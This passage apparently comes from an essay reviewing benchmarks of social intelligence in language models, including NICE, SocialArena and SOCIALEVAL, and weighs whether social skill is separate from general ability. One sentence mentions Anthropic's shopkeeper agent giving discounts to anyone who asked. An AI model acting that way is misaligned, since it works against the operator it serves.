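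The behavioural task also differs from persuading someone, because a model can recognise the better of two replies without being able to write either. The successful replies were 56% longer on average, so a model could often pick them by length, without using any information about the reader. When Zamani and colleagues removed the pairs with the most unequal lengths, all the models did slightly worse, but their ranking hardly changed. Only three people took the tests for comparison, so the results provide little evidence about whether the two skills are separate in people.

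In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for unevenness across a wider range of social skills. They worked with experts to define 11 dimensions of social intelligence and wrote 137 questions, set mostly in Chinese contexts. Each question involves ranking three responses to a situation from best to worst, and only the exact order counts as correct. Five models averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for 14 people. Communication was the only dimension where people had a statistically clear lead.

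| | All questions | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 72.5 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.1 | 50.0 |
| People | 70.4 | 51.8 |

In one question about a first meeting, one possible response was to bow "at 180 degrees". About 71% of people ranked this as the worst option. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked it second, and GPT-5.5's explanation was that the bow was polite.

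Qi and colleagues infer that communication may be a relatively independent skill, because the models that did best overall did worst at it. The evidence is thin. Only 12 questions test communication, so the gap between the best and worst models amounts to fewer than two questions. The researchers also ran each of the five models three times and appear to have treated the runs as 15 separate models, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The models answered the communication questions by ranking prewritten responses, so a low score could reflect poor judgement of a situation as much as poor communication.

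In SocialArena, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a model plays a character in a situation such as a tense reunion between two former coworkers. It first writes down what the characters feel, want and believe, and then writes a reply. Annotators cast 17,676 votes comparing pairs of replies from 15 models and explained their choices. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is a greater weakness than their understanding, because six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments concerned behaviour, and most of these comments were negative.

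However, the number of complaints measures ability only indirectly. People may find it easier to criticise a tactless reply than a mistaken belief about a character's motives. The instructions also told annotators to reward a better analysis only if it led to better behaviour, so the two judgements were not independent.

Wang and colleagues call social intelligence "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, or almost unrelated to it. They base this on pairs of models, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that have similar scores in science and programming but very different scores in SocialArena. They do not report a correlation across all 15 models, but the smaller models came last, which suggests that the two abilities are correlated.

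Pairs like these would occur even if social performance correlated strongly with general ability. Suppose SocialArena loaded at 0.80 on the models' general factor, as emotional intelligence does in people. Among models with identical general ability, the standard deviation of SocialArena scores would still be 60% of that among all models (√(1 − 0.80²) = 0.60). The pairs are evidence that general ability does not fully determine social performance, but they are far from enough to show that the two are unrelated.

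If these models have a social ability separate from general intelligence, it does not carry over evenly from one test or situation to another. Qwen3.5-397B was the best model at choosing persuasive replies but did much worse than Qwen3-Max in SocialArena. Rankings in SocialArena also varied between settings such as friendship, family and romance.

### A separate faculty, or different data and goals

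A model that is better at mathematics than at dealing with people may lack a mechanism for social reasoning, may have seen too few relevant examples, or may have learned to pursue the wrong goal. Any of these could produce the same test scores.

Monroe and colleagues' chess network design could learn either to predict people's moves or to beat other engines, depending on the games it trained on. A language model could similarly learn separate social and mathematical skills by the same method. Uneven data would also explain why models simulate some countries much better than others, while a missing social faculty would not explain this difference.

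Goals can also hide an ability a model already has. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 153 branching stories in which a model plays the main character and chooses what to say at each turning point. Every character has a social goal, such as escaping a bully. In separate questions, the model has to pick the line that shows a particular skill, such as persuasion.

The best models were only 3.2 percentage points behind the average of 20 graduate students at picking the right line in Chinese, and 4.6 points behind in English. The gaps in reaching the goal were larger, at 23.8 points in Chinese and 17.2 in English. The models preferred kind and cooperative lines even when these led to failure, so they may have understood the situation but been unwilling to do what it required. The same may be true of Anthropic's shopkeeper, which gave discounts to anyone who asked. But reaching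 a goal also takes several good choices in a row, so small errors of understanding could add up and explain part of the larger gap. The models tested, which included o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind today's strongest.

Chen and colleagues also examined activity inside some models and reported that different interpersonal skills relied on different groups of artificial neurons, especially in larger models. They compared this to specialised areas of the human brain. But a division between persuasion and cooperation, for example, does not show that social skills as a whole are separate from mathematical ability. Researchers could test for that separation by switching off the neurons most active in social tasks and checking whether a model still solves equations but misjudges people.

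Training experiments could separate the three explanations more directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on negotiation and another on an equal amount of mathematics, then test both on tasks neither had practised, such as comforting a friend or recognising sarcasm. If the model has the wrong goal, a clear instruction or a reward for results should improve its score without teaching it anything new about people. If it lacks data, training should help mainly with situations like those in the new examples. If social tasks draw on a general social faculty, practising negotiation should also make the model better at comforting people and recognising sarcasm, while the same amount of mathematics should not.

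Garcia and Isik's work on video models is a small step in this direction. Training the models on people's judgements of everyday scenes also improved their performance on animated shapes, so they had learned something about social interaction that applied beyond the training examples. A comparison with training on equally detailed judgements about objects would show whether the improvement depended on the social content.
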